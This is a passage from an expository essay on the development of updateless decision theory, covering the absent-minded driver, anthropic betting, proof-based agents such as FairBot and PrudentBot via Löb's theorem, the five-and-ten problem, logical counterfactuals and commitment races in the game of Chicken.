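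Comparing whole policies quickly becomes impractical because their number grows extremely fast. An agent that chooses between two actions at each of ten steps, with a yes-or-no observation between one step and the next, has 1,023 possible histories to plan for and about 10³⁰⁸ policies to compare. UDT1.1 is therefore more a definition of the right choice than a program anyone could run. It also requires copies to have the same preferences. Dai described a harder case in which two otherwise identical agents must again choose differently, but one good outcome gives them 4 and 5 respectively, and the other gives them 5 and 4. The agents rank the policies differently, so no single policy is best for both, and Dai could see no principled way for them to decide.

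Within those limits, the repair was unusually tidy. Dai found a case a few lines long in which his rule plainly failed, traced the failure to one step and changed that step. The new rule kept the earlier results, since in counterfactual mugging only one input matters and the best policy contains the same answer as before. Most of the group soon adopted the new version, and later accounts treat it as the standard one. Nesov, a partial exception, thought the post was a step in the right direction but hoped that a better account of the mathematical intuition would let agents go on deciding locally. The change was easy to accept because everyone already agreed on the right answer to Dai's case, and nobody wanted to defend a theory that leaves two cooperating copies with nothing when $20 is on offer. There is less agreement about the mugging, where many people defend refusing to pay.

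### The absent-minded driver

Agreement had been much harder to reach on the absent-minded driver, the economists' puzzle that had helped to motivate UDT. It comes from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. Leaving at the first of the two identical exits is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4 and driving past both is worth 1. If the driver can't randomize, her best plan is never to exit, which is worth 1. If she can, the best plan, continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit, is worth a little more:

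4 × 2/3 × 1/3 + (2/3)² = 4/3

On reaching an exit, she may wonder whether to change the plan. Let α be her probability that this is the first exit, and p her new probability of continuing, here and at any later exit. The trip now seems to be worth:

α[p² + 4p(1 − p)] + (1 − α)[p + 4(1 − p)]

This expected payoff is highest when p = (7α − 3)/(6α), which equals 2/3 only if she is certain that she is at the first exit. With the α of 3/5 that her original plan implies, the best p is 1/3. By this calculation, she can expect 1.8 if she switches and 1.6 if she doesn't. But a driver who always continues with probability 1/3 averages only 1, less than the 4/3 she could have averaged.

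Commenters on Dai's post about the puzzle pointed to two faults in this reasoning. It holds α fixed at 3/5, although α depends on p. It also double-counts any trip that reaches both exits, once from each, although the driver is paid only once. Correcting only the first fault gives an optimal p of about 0.53. Correcting both gives 2/3 again.

Piccione and Rubinstein saw a conflict between two principles. One is that a person with a good plan has no reason to revise it unless she learns something new or her tastes change. The driver always knew she would reach an exit, so reaching one tells her nothing new. The other is that she should maximize her expected payoff given what she now believes. The only strategy she would not revise when she recalculates at an exit is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19. They thought committing to the original plan was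 obviously the right rule of behavior, but had no firm view on how to resolve the paradox.

One resolution they explored treats the driver as two separate selves, one at each exit. If she takes it as given that she will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, then exiting and continuing at this one are both worth 1.6, so she has no reason to depart from the plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry defended this approach in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) and concluded that there was no paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver’s Paradox* (1997) that they saw no compelling reason why a driver should treat her behavior at an identical exit as fixed while she changes it at this one. They reviewed several other responses, most of which recommended the original plan, though on differing assumptions, and one of which led to the 4/9 strategy instead. They wrote that they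 were "still confused" about the resolution and agreed with the game theorist Ken Binmore that the way forward would stay mysterious until theorists had satisfactory algorithmic models of the players.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009), Dai asked why professional decision theorists had not reached the solution that LessWrong had more or less settled on. In this problem, a UDT agent works out the best plan from the starting point and carries it out. Dai objected that the rule of Aumann and colleagues is more complicated and can approve plans that are not the best. When the driver can't randomize, the rule approves no plan, because she should exit here if she expects to continue at the other exit, and continue here if she expects to exit there. This problem resembles the flaw Dai later found in UDT1, since in both cases the agent evaluates one move at a time.

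Dai offered several guesses about why the economists hadn't given the simple answer. Perhaps it was too obvious to publish, seemed too alien for human beings, or ignored a probability that intuitively ought to matter. Perhaps, too, they weren't thinking about an AI that could rewrite itself, or were treating one inconsistency in isolation from the related puzzles. The last guess is the most interesting, because a rule that looks evasive in one puzzle is more attractive if it handles five. But the comparison is a little unfair, since Piccione and Rubinstein had already endorsed the original plan. They couldn't explain why recalculating leads the driver astray, and UDT doesn't explain that either. Dai conceded in the comments that UDT makes no use of the probability of being at the first exit, and that this was not very satisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

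His solution also had the gap that he repaired in 2010. To let the agent randomize, he gave it a random string as input at each exit and had it return "exit" on a third of the possible strings. An agent can arrive at that fraction only by considering all the strings together, but UDT1, as he had published it, considers only the string it has received.

### Are beliefs about location really preferences?

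An agent that never asks which exit it has reached avoids a question on which experts disagree. Piccione and Rubinstein found two reasonable ways to set α. Under the driver's original plan, counting visits gives 3/5, and dividing the probability of each trip equally among the exits it reaches gives 2/3. Sleeping Beauty raises the same issue. Counting awakenings gives heads a probability of a third, and dividing the probability of each coin outcome equally among its awakenings gives a half. Philosophers have general versions of these rules. Under the self-indication assumption, one should reason as if picked at random from all the observers who might exist, and under the self-sampling assumption, only from those who actually do.

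Piccione and Rubinstein showed that someone who uses the second method can lose money. Put in terms of Sleeping Beauty, their bet pays $1.10 if the coin landed heads and costs $1 if it landed tails, and she may take it each time she wakes. If she gives heads a probability of a half, the bet looks worth 5 cents and she always accepts. But on tails she wakes twice and loses $2, so accepting costs her 45 cents on average:

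0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $2 = −$0.45

An updateless agent makes this calculation before the experiment and adopts the policy of refusing, without assigning a probability to heads when it wakes.

Now suppose that tails creates two copies with separate wallets, instead of waking one person twice. An agent that maximizes its copies' total money will refuse the bet, because the total is the same as before. An agent that maximizes their average money will accept, because each copy loses only $1 on tails, which makes the policy worth 5 cents. The first agent bets like someone who gives heads a probability of one third, and the second like someone who gives it one half. Several people on LessWrong concluded that the rival rules are really different preferences about copies. Dai had already suggested, more broadly, that probabilities of possible worlds might represent how much an agent cares about each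 of them.

The idea fits Parfit's hitchhiker, where there is exactly one traveler whatever happens, so the total and the average are the same, and the two rules also agree. It also helps with Yudkowsky's red room. An agent that cares about the total bets at even odds, as UDT1 does. If the agent instead cares about the average over all the copies, then when the coin lands heads, a win by the one copy in a red room barely changes that average, because a googolplex of other copies are in green rooms. That agent bets as though the coin had almost certainly landed tails, which matches many people's intuition.

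Yet translating the rules into preferences may sidestep the original question. People who disagree about Sleeping Beauty don't usually think they are disagreeing about how to value copies. Beauty can also wonder which day it is when she has no bet to make, and the translation gives her a policy for every bet without answering that question. It also gives no reason to prefer the total to the average, so the old dispute could continue as a dispute about values. And it is little use to an agent that cares only about itself, whichever copy that turns out to be.

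A commenter on *The Absent-Minded Driver* argued that no question remains to be answered, because "I am at the first exit and not the second" is not a well-defined event. An event must be either true or false of each trip, and on some trips the driver is at both exits. This would explain why the recalculation fails, and it would make it a virtue of the updateless approach that it doesn't address the driver's location. But whenever the driver stops to think, she is at one exit or the other, and she could learn which by reading a road sign.

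## Agents that prove theorems about their own choices, 2010 to 2014

The economists who studied the absent-minded driver had wanted algorithmic models of the players. In 2010 the programmer Vladimir Slepnev posted one on LessWrong that can be described in a few lines. He replaced the "mathematical intuition" that Dai's theory had left unexplained with a search for mathematical proofs. Over the next four years, he and others showed that two proof-searching programs with different code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. They also found that a valid proof can lead such a program to take $5 when it could have had $10.

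### Searching for proofs

Slepnev's post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes a world of two deterministic programs. The world program calls the agent program, uses its answer and returns the agent's utility as a number. The agent can read the code of both programs.

The agent examines every proof up to some maximum length and notes each theorem of the form "if the agent returns a, the world returns u". It picks the theorem with the highest u and returns its a. In Newcomb's problem, two such theorems have short proofs because they follow from the world's code alone. Returning "one box" yields $1,000,000 and returning "two boxes" yields $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

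The agent will return only one answer, so any "if–then" statement about the other answer has a false premise, and in standard logic such a statement is true whatever follows the "then". If the agent takes one box, for example, it is true that if it takes two boxes, it gets a billion dollars. If the agent found a proof of that statement, it would take two boxes. But it can also prove that two boxes yield only $1,000, and the two theorems together imply that it doesn't take two boxes. The proof system would then have proved something false. So if the system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the agent never finds a proof of the statement about the billion.

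Slepnev thought this gave a workable meaning to the claim that a deterministic agent "could" do something it won't do. He credited the underlying ideas to Nesov, Dai and Yudkowsky.

His agent receives no observations, so it has no policy to choose. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a version that chooses policies, called proof-based UDT. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it goes through the policies and checks whether Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the policy leads to that outcome. It returns the first policy for which there is such a proof.

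They illustrated the algorithm with a blackmail problem. A researcher who has studied the agent's code can release a virus that will cost both of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The algorithm first looks for a policy that provably loses nothing. Refusing to pay is one, because the researcher won't release the virus if he foresees a refusal. A CDT agent would pay once the virus was out, so the researcher would release it.

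### Löb's theorem and FairBot

Economists and computer scientists had already studied prisoner's dilemmas between programs that can read each other's code. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) defined the title term as a set of programs, one per player, such that no player could do better by submitting a different one. His program for the prisoner's dilemma compares the two players' code as text, cooperates if they match and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and a player who switches to anything else faces defection. Tennenholtz extended the method to other games, where it can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least as much as the others could hold her down to.

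This approach is fragile because the programs must match exactly. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes the other defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues wanted programs that respond to an opponent's behavior, regardless of how its code is written. Their paper came out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013.

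Their simplest program, FairBot, looks for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if there is one and defects if there isn't. As long as PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a defector. It is harder to see what FairBot does against another FairBot, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem equally consistent.

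A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter. Write PA ⊢ φ for "PA proves φ". A statement about proofs can be encoded as a statement about numbers, so PA can also express the claim that it proves φ, written □φ. Löb's theorem is then:

If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ

In words, if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then PA proves φ. PA can therefore prove this conditional only for statements it can already prove, which is surprising because the conditional seems safe to accept for any φ.

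The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA with "not φ" added as an axiom proves that φ is not provable in PA. φ is unprovable in PA exactly when adding "not φ" to PA leads to no contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. "Not φ" therefore contradicts PA, so PA proves φ.

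Now take two FairBots, perhaps in different programming languages. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof runs as follows:

1. PA can verify from the code that □A → B and □B → A, because each program cooperates if it can prove that the other does.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each of them separately, so □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
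3. Putting these together, PA proves that □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Slepnev. The two programs can use different axioms, as long as their systems have enough in common.

Löb's theorem does not itself favor cooperation. FairBots cooperate with each other because their designer had them look for proofs of cooperation. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also study CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, by the same reasoning with the two actions swapped.

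### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, even though FairBot could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues considered this a serious fault. They compared cooperating with CooperateBot to infecting your friends to repay a cold virus for not mutating into something worse.

Their improved program, PrudentBot, needs two proofs before it cooperates. One is a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it. The other is a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test. The table shows how these programs behave, with the name CliqueBot for Tennenholtz's program:

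| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against an exact copy | Against a copy with an added comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

PrudentBot and FairBot also cooperate with each other. PrudentBot's second proof, that its opponent defects against DefectBot, has to be in PA+1, a stronger system that adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it can't prove that no PA proof shows DefectBot cooperating, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it could not cooperate even with itself.

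The test against a third party is also necessary. Suppose a program considers only proofs about how its opponent treats it, and PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The program can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it must cooperate with both.

Barasz and colleagues hoped to show that some program of this type was the best possible, but found several obstacles. For any two of these programs that ever behave differently, there is a third program that cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Games with more than one good outcome, where players must also agree on which to aim for, remained an open problem.

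Nobody disputes these theorems, and two of the paper's authors wrote a program that checked the results, but a two-boxer can accept them all. Submitting FairBot causes the opponent's program to read FairBot's code and respond to it, so a causal decision theorist has an ordinary causal reason to submit it. Lewis's prisoners can't influence each other this way. FairBot also doesn't compare outcomes, since its code never refers to the payoffs. The theorems show what certain fixed rules do when they play each other, whereas the philosophical dispute is about how an agent should choose. Barasz and colleagues answered "no, not yet" when asked whether intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mainly because real agents can't reliably exchange source code.

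### How long the proofs have to be

FairBot's search may never end, because PA has infinitely many proofs. A FairBot that can be run in practice must stop searching at some maximum proof length, k. Andrew Critch's 2016 paper gives a version of Löb's theorem for this case, and two such FairBots cooperate if k is large enough. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists how large k must be as an open problem and suggests that mathematicians start by tabulating the smallest k that works for specific pairs of programs.

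Duclaux and colleagues have checked much of the theory with limited proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. AI agents wrote most of their code, which is about 159,000 lines long. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), an abstract from the ICML machine-learning conference, describes an AI system that proved 40 of the 45 outcomes among nine programs without human help.

Duclaux and colleagues also settled, for their proof system, what happens when the limited FairBot meets CupodBot. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout both programs and every proof leaves each proof valid and the same length, and turns each program into the other. The two must therefore take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

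Other pairings remain open for a reason related to PrudentBot's need for PA+1. One program searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. It cooperates with FairBot, but only because its search fails. To cooperate in return, FairBot must prove within k symbols that a search of length k fails. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. An unlimited program can move to a stronger system, as PrudentBot does, but a limited one can only use a larger k.

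Other researchers avoid proofs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that run their opponent's code to see what it does. Two programs that always did this would simulate each other forever, so each sometimes acts without simulating. Levine reports that supporters consider this approach more robust and less mind-bending than one based on Löb's theorem.

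### The five-and-ten problem

FairBot follows a fixed rule, whereas Slepnev's agent compares its options, and there the same theorem can do harm. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, and its utility is the amount it takes. Let A be its action and U its utility, and call this statement X:

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)

The second half looks false. Yet an agent that acts on the first proof it finds about its options can go wrong like this:

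1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of X. It compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5.
2. The first half of X is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is true as well, because its premise, A = 10, is false.
3. So if the agent finds a proof of X, X is true. If the search is certain to find a proof of X whenever one exists, PA can verify from the code that □X → X.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.
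5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent made no logical error, and everything it proved is true. It didn't take the $10 because it had proved that taking the $10 would be bad, but the statement it proved was true only because it didn't take the $10.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the third step confuses a statement's being provable with the agent's finding the proof. A search might first find the proof that taking $10 yields $10, and an agent built to look specifically for X is hardly trying to maximize anything. The objection is right that the failure depends on how the agent searches. Slepnev's 2010 agent avoids it if its limit on proof length is high enough to include the proof about the $10. That agent reads every proof within the limit before acting and chooses the action with the highest proven payoff, so it would take the $10.

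In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev met the difficulty by making the proof search part of the example. A separate program looks for a proof that the worse action is best and gives it to the agent, which checks the proof, finds it valid and acts on it. Löb's theorem shows that such a proof exists, so an agent can choose a bad action even when the proofs it is given are valid. Slepnev credited Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem.

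This could also happen by accident. Suppose the world program does a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The honest proof becomes longer because it must include the calculation, which the spurious proof can leave out. An agent that tries short proofs first may then find the spurious one.

Dai's mathematical intuition, which is probabilistic, has the same weakness. A commenter on the 2010 post imagined a world in which action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. If the intuition assigns 99% probability to action 1 yielding 1, and the same probability to action 2 yielding 5, the agent takes action 2. Both predictions are then true, the first because the agent never takes action 1, so nobody could call the intuition inaccurate. While the intuition was only a placeholder, nobody had to say which true conditionals an agent should act on. Writing out the agent in full exposed that question,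 which was progress even without an answer.

### Attempted repairs

The length limit in Slepnev's first agent was an arbitrary number that nobody could derive from the world's code. If it was too low, the agent would miss the honest proofs. He and Nesov found a neater solution, which he published in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent can ask an oracle whether a statement is provable, and it follows three steps:

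1. If the system proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a utility that the system proves would follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest utility.

In the first step, called "playing chicken with the universe," the agent takes any action that the proof system proves it won't take. In the five-and-ten problem, the system proves from the world's code that taking $10 yields $10. If it also proved that taking $10 yields $0, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent would then take it, and the system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system therefore never proves the spurious statement, so the first step is never triggered and the agent takes the $10.

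The result gave a clear sense in which an action could be optimal, but no computer can contain such an oracle, and the agent fails if it can't find a utility for some action. Slepnev said that he had no good account of games between players with different payoffs or different code. Nesov had hoped that the rule would explain counterfactuals in general, but he soon decided that it was less interesting than he had thought. One could get much the same effect by replacing the agent with an equivalent one that the proof system couldn't analyze, but that required first finding every copy of the agent in the world, which was the original difficulty.

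Readers suggested other repairs. One was to ignore any conditional whose shortest proof works by showing that its premise is false. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this by adjusting the proof system so that some proofs became longer than others. Another was to have the agent occasionally act at random, so that it could never be certain of avoiding an action. But in Newcomb's problem, the agent and Omega's copy of it would then have to make the same random choices.

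Researchers returned to the idea of random actions when they tried agents based on logical induction, a method in which imaginary traders bet on mathematical statements and the market prices serve as probabilities. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader that bets heavily that one action would turn out badly. The agent avoids the action, so the bet is never tested and the trader loses nothing. Random actions would test the bet, but they may give misleading evidence. For example, Soares and Fallenstein imagined an agent that takes its best action only when cosmic rays hit its circuits. It would associate that action with being damaged and might pay to have itself reset.

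Proof-based UDT needs no special rule to avoid the five-and-ten problem when it reasons about itself. If PA proved that the algorithm would not choose some policy, PA would also prove that choosing it led to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false premise. The algorithm looks first for proofs of the best outcome, so it would choose that policy, contrary to what PA had proved.

The algorithm's ability to predict other players can put it at a disadvantage. Slepnev devised a game in which two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. A human who knows that the algorithm will predict her choice writes 9, and the algorithm writes 1 because any higher number would leave it with nothing.

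The protection also disappears when the algorithm evaluates anything other than itself. Soares and Fallenstein took a program that always outputs "Low", in a world where "High" would earn 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. PA easily proves that this program never outputs "Med", and therefore that if it did, it would earn 3. The algorithm may then name "Med" as the program's best choice, depending on the order in which it checks the options. Explaining why this is wrong requires a theory of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a program's output were different. Soares and Fallenstein were not sure the question made sense for such a simple program, and asked whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

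## Where the programme stalled

In September 2023 Dai posted a list of the problems that had beaten him. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) covers questions he had tried to answer, or had hoped others would, before he mostly gave up decision theory for metaphilosophy. He was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track. As far as he knew, nobody had a definitive solution to any of the seven problems, and most were "wide open":

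- People seem to have values that refer to themselves in particular. Agents with such values would want to rewrite themselves, and UDT gets around this by assuming that agents don't have them.
- Agents can gain by committing themselves before they learn about one another, and the obvious updateless remedy is hard to make work.
- UDT turns rival views about one's location into rival preferences. Dai asked whether that is right and where the preferences would come from.
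- In some populations, a few CDT agents do better than the UDT agents around them.
- Games are generally more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
- UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code. Human beings can't, so it is unclear how they should reason about correlations between their decisions and other people's.
- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a logical counterfactual, or of its rival, the logical conditional.

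In the population puzzle, nine agents in ten follow UDT and the rest follow CDT, nobody can tell which is which, and random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma once. As in the psychological twins case, a cooperator gets $1,000,000 if her partner cooperates and nothing otherwise, and a defector gets $1,000 more in either case. If the UDT agents cooperate, they average $900,000, far more than the $1,000 they would each get if they all defected. The CDT agents defect and average $901,000. This is awkward for anyone who recommends UDT on the grounds that its followers end up richer. The CDT agents do this well only because they live among cooperators, but the same is true of the UDT agents.

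### Supposing a different output

A UDT agent compares what would happen if its program returned different outputs. But the program is deterministic, so all but one of these outputs are mathematically impossible. The agent therefore relies on counterpossibles, which are claims about what would follow if something impossible were true. Soares and Fallenstein argued that a decision theory for machines embedded in their environment needs an account of such claims.

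It is hard to say what would follow if an algorithm's output were different, because a single false equation implies others throughout arithmetic. If 123 × 456 were 56,089 instead of 56,088, then 56,088 would equal 56,089. Subtracting 56,088 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by a million gives 0 = 1,000,000, so Omega's empty box and its full box would contain the same amount. A useful counterfactual has to change some mathematical facts along with the output and hold the others fixed. Mathematical facts have no causal order to guide that choice, whereas with physical events people can change what comes later and leave the past alone.

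Yudkowsky draws the order in by hand, with arrows from the output of the agent's computation to everything that depends on it. This works well for two identical calculators, but somebody has to decide which other systems belong downstream. An exact copy does and a rock doesn't, but a program with different code that reasons in nearly the same way is a harder case. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) argued that without a measure of when two agents are similar enough, an agent using this kind of theory would cooperate reliably only with copies that match it down to the source code.

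According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, LessWrong's reference page on the subject, Dai was holding out for logical conditionals, a method based on ordinary conditional probability. The agent starts out uncertain what its program will return, treats each possible output as evidence, and asks what else would probably be true given that output. This method doesn't require a graph, but it breaks down once the agent becomes certain of its output, since the other outputs then have probability zero. Even when the agent is far from certain, it may never test a groundless belief that some action is disastrous.

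Proof search, the other method that Soares and Fallenstein examined, ran into the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent takes $5 because it has proved that taking $10 would be worse. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) dealt with that problem "by decree". It treats one system of reasoning as the authority on what would have happened, so if that system proves that taking the $10 would have been worse, that counts as true. This removes the contradiction but leaves no basis for calling the system's answer mistaken.

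An experimenter can test a claim about a physical counterfactual by setting up a similar situation and doing something different. But a deterministic program always returns the same output for the same input, so nobody can observe what would have followed from a different output. Researchers have had to judge each definition of such a counterfactual by whether it leads to decisions they already think are right, and they disagree about those decisions. That is probably the main reason no definition has won acceptance.

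### A coin made of arithmetic

Counterfactual mugging becomes much harder if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin toss. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes Dai's version, in which the outcome depends on whether the millionth digit is odd or even. When Omega makes its offer, the agent will have enough computing power to work out the digit, but its designer has to write its decision algorithm earlier, when nobody knows the digit.

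The stakes are the same as in Nesov's original puzzle. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid on even. The designer considers even and odd equally likely, so paying looks as good to her as it did with an ordinary coin. She therefore wants the agent to pay even when it can see a proof that the digit is even.

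UDT1.1 doesn't pay if it has enough computing power. It sets its observations aside before it chooses a policy, but it still uses all the mathematics it can do. If its mathematical intuition can calculate the digit, it gives "even" a probability of one and "odd" a probability of zero. The $10,000 then adds nothing to the expected utility, just as it adds nothing for an agent that updates on the result of an ordinary coin toss. A weaker version of the same agent, unable to calculate the digit, would pay. In a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Dai confirmed that the UDT1 theories update on logical facts, and added that he had tried to fix this in UDT2, but not very satisfactorily.

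Dai wrote up UDT2 on a mailing list in January 2011 and posted it publicly in 2019 in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. A UDT2 agent goes back to an earlier state of knowledge, uses a little computation to look for the best policy from there, and then applies that policy to everything it now knows. In the pi puzzle, the earlier state doesn't include the digit, so the policy is to pay. Dai originally developed UDT2 because he worried that an agent could weaken its own bargaining position by simulating another agent, which he called the "unintentional simulation" problem.

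UDT2 doesn't settle how far back the agent should go or how long it should think once there. If it goes back too far, a hasty and ignorant reasoner sets policy for a much better informed one. Suppose Omega returns every week and uses the same digit each time. A fully updateless agent pays $5,200 a year, indefinitely, because of a possibility it could rule out with a pocket computer.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, spent years trying to combine UDT with learning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses an ordinary coin with an unknown bias to illustrate what a good solution would do. Omega tosses the coin several times in front of the agent before the toss that counts. On heads, Omega asks for $10. On tails, it pays $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular practice tosses,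 the agent should estimate the bias from them and pay as long as the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and treat the coin as fair. An agent using UDT1.1 takes the practice tosses into account exactly when Omega does.

Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat its own calculations in the same way, using the results unless it has good reason not to. Nobody knows how to build such an agent. When an agent sees a coin land, it is clear what it has observed, but an agent that learns by thinking changes its beliefs without observing anything. Its initial beliefs are also much worse. Logical induction, the leading theory of logical uncertainty, did not solve these problems, because its early beliefs can be almost anything and a policy that looks good according to them may be arbitrary.

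Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on the problem, raised a more basic difficulty in a 2023 draft report. One can describe a world in which an ordinary coin fell the other way, but one cannot coherently imagine an agent that is able to compute the digit finding a different one. If the agent in the imagined world calculates correctly, it gets the true digit, which contradicts the supposition. If it gets another digit, it has made a mistake, or its arithmetic differs from ours in ways that nobody has specified. Dai made a related point in 2026. Someone who thinks that all possible worlds exist has a reason to keep caring about the ones she doesn't observe, but it seems to make no sense to say that impossible ones exist too.

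Some people think this makes the problem sound deeper than it is. In the discussion of *In defense of open minded UDT* (2024), one participant expected that an agent in the world where the digit is odd would simply find it to be odd. This describes what the agent would see but doesn't explain how that world's mathematics could be consistent. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* suggested that the agent might be wrong about the digit. It can't check the whole calculation at once, so it could be a deluded version of itself, and its decision to pay might benefit the real one. A commenter answered that this replaces the agent with one that malfunctions, which is a poor guide to what a sound agent should do. The essayist also conceded that the idea might fail for an agent that could check the whole calculation at once.

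Others say that whether the agent should pay depends entirely on how Omega makes its prediction. If Omega edits the agent's belief about the digit, along with whatever follows from that belief, and watches what the edited agent does, then paying is plainly the better policy. But no one has a general procedure for editing a mind in this way. A skeptic on the forum suggested trying it on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A belief about a single digit of pi is at least fairly isolated from an agent's other beliefs. If Omega's coin were instead the question of whether there are infinitely many primes, an agent that believed there were finitely many would have to be wrong about much other mathematics, and the result would depend on which other beliefs Omega chose to change.

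### Racing to commit

Dai's worry about simulating a rival for too long leads to another of the seven problems, which is easiest to see in the game of Chicken. Alice and Bob drive toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose the payoffs are these:

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | $5 each | Alice $1, Bob $10 |
| Alice goes straight | Alice $10, Bob $1 | Each loses $100 |

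If Alice knows that Bob has irrevocably committed to going straight, she does best to swerve and take her dollar. Bob therefore gains by committing first and making sure she knows it. Alice has the same incentive. If both commit before learning what the other has done, they crash.

Let q be the chance that Bob commits without looking. If he doesn't, he will see any commitment Alice makes and swerve. If neither commits, both swerve. Committing is then worth 10 − 110q dollars to Alice, and waiting is worth 5 − 4q. She should commit whenever q is below about 4.7%, so she has reason to take the risk if Bob is very likely to look first.

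A program can win the race even if it was built second. If Alice can work out from Bob's source code that he will go straight, she is in the same position as if he had already moved. The outcome depends on which of them decides before thinking about the other's decision, an ordering that the forum calls logical time. Each therefore has a reason to decide after as little thought as possible, and agents that decide this way are likely to commit to something foolish.

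An updateless agent seems well placed to avoid this, since it can choose a policy without considering what it has learned about Bob. If it judges from its initial beliefs that yielding to such commitments is a bad policy, discovering one won't change its choice. But two updateless agents can still crash if each starts out expecting the other to yield. The problem then lies in their initial beliefs, which nobody has chosen with Chicken in mind.

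One proposal is to make bullying unprofitable. Alice regards $5 each as fair, so her program cooperates with any program that accepts this split. If Bob's program is committed to going straight, hers goes straight one time in twenty and otherwise swerves. His commitment then earns him $4.50 on average, less than the $5 he could have had by swerving, so he has no reason to make it. This works only if Bob considers Alice's policy before he commits. If he commits without doing so, she loses $4.05 on average, whereas always swerving would have earned her $1. If they disagree about what is fair, they may also end up punishing each other.

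Another proposal is to be updateless about observations but to update on calculations. Such an agent has no reason to avoid thinking, and it can still one-box and cooperate with its copies. It would refuse to pay when Omega's coin is a digit of pi, but the proposal's defenders doubt that such offers are common. Soto answered that similar situations may well arise in bargaining, and that agents can't count on everyone else to give up the advantage of committing early.

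He also doubted that full updatelessness was a solution. He thought it was the only way for an agent to be sure of never regretting what it learns, but that its drawbacks were too serious. The world, and especially the other agents in it, is too complicated for an agent's initial beliefs to account for everything that matters, so the agent would bind itself permanently based on poor information. Yudkowsky, by Soto's account, thinks superintelligent agents would very likely avoid these traps. They disagree partly about what such agents' beliefs would be like, and more work on decision theory may not settle that.

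### Values with a "me" in them

UDT's utility function, which ranks the ways the world's programs might run, has no term for "me". A UDT agent can care about whoever fits a certain description, but not about itself as such. Most people seem to care about themselves as such, and Dai put this problem first on his list.

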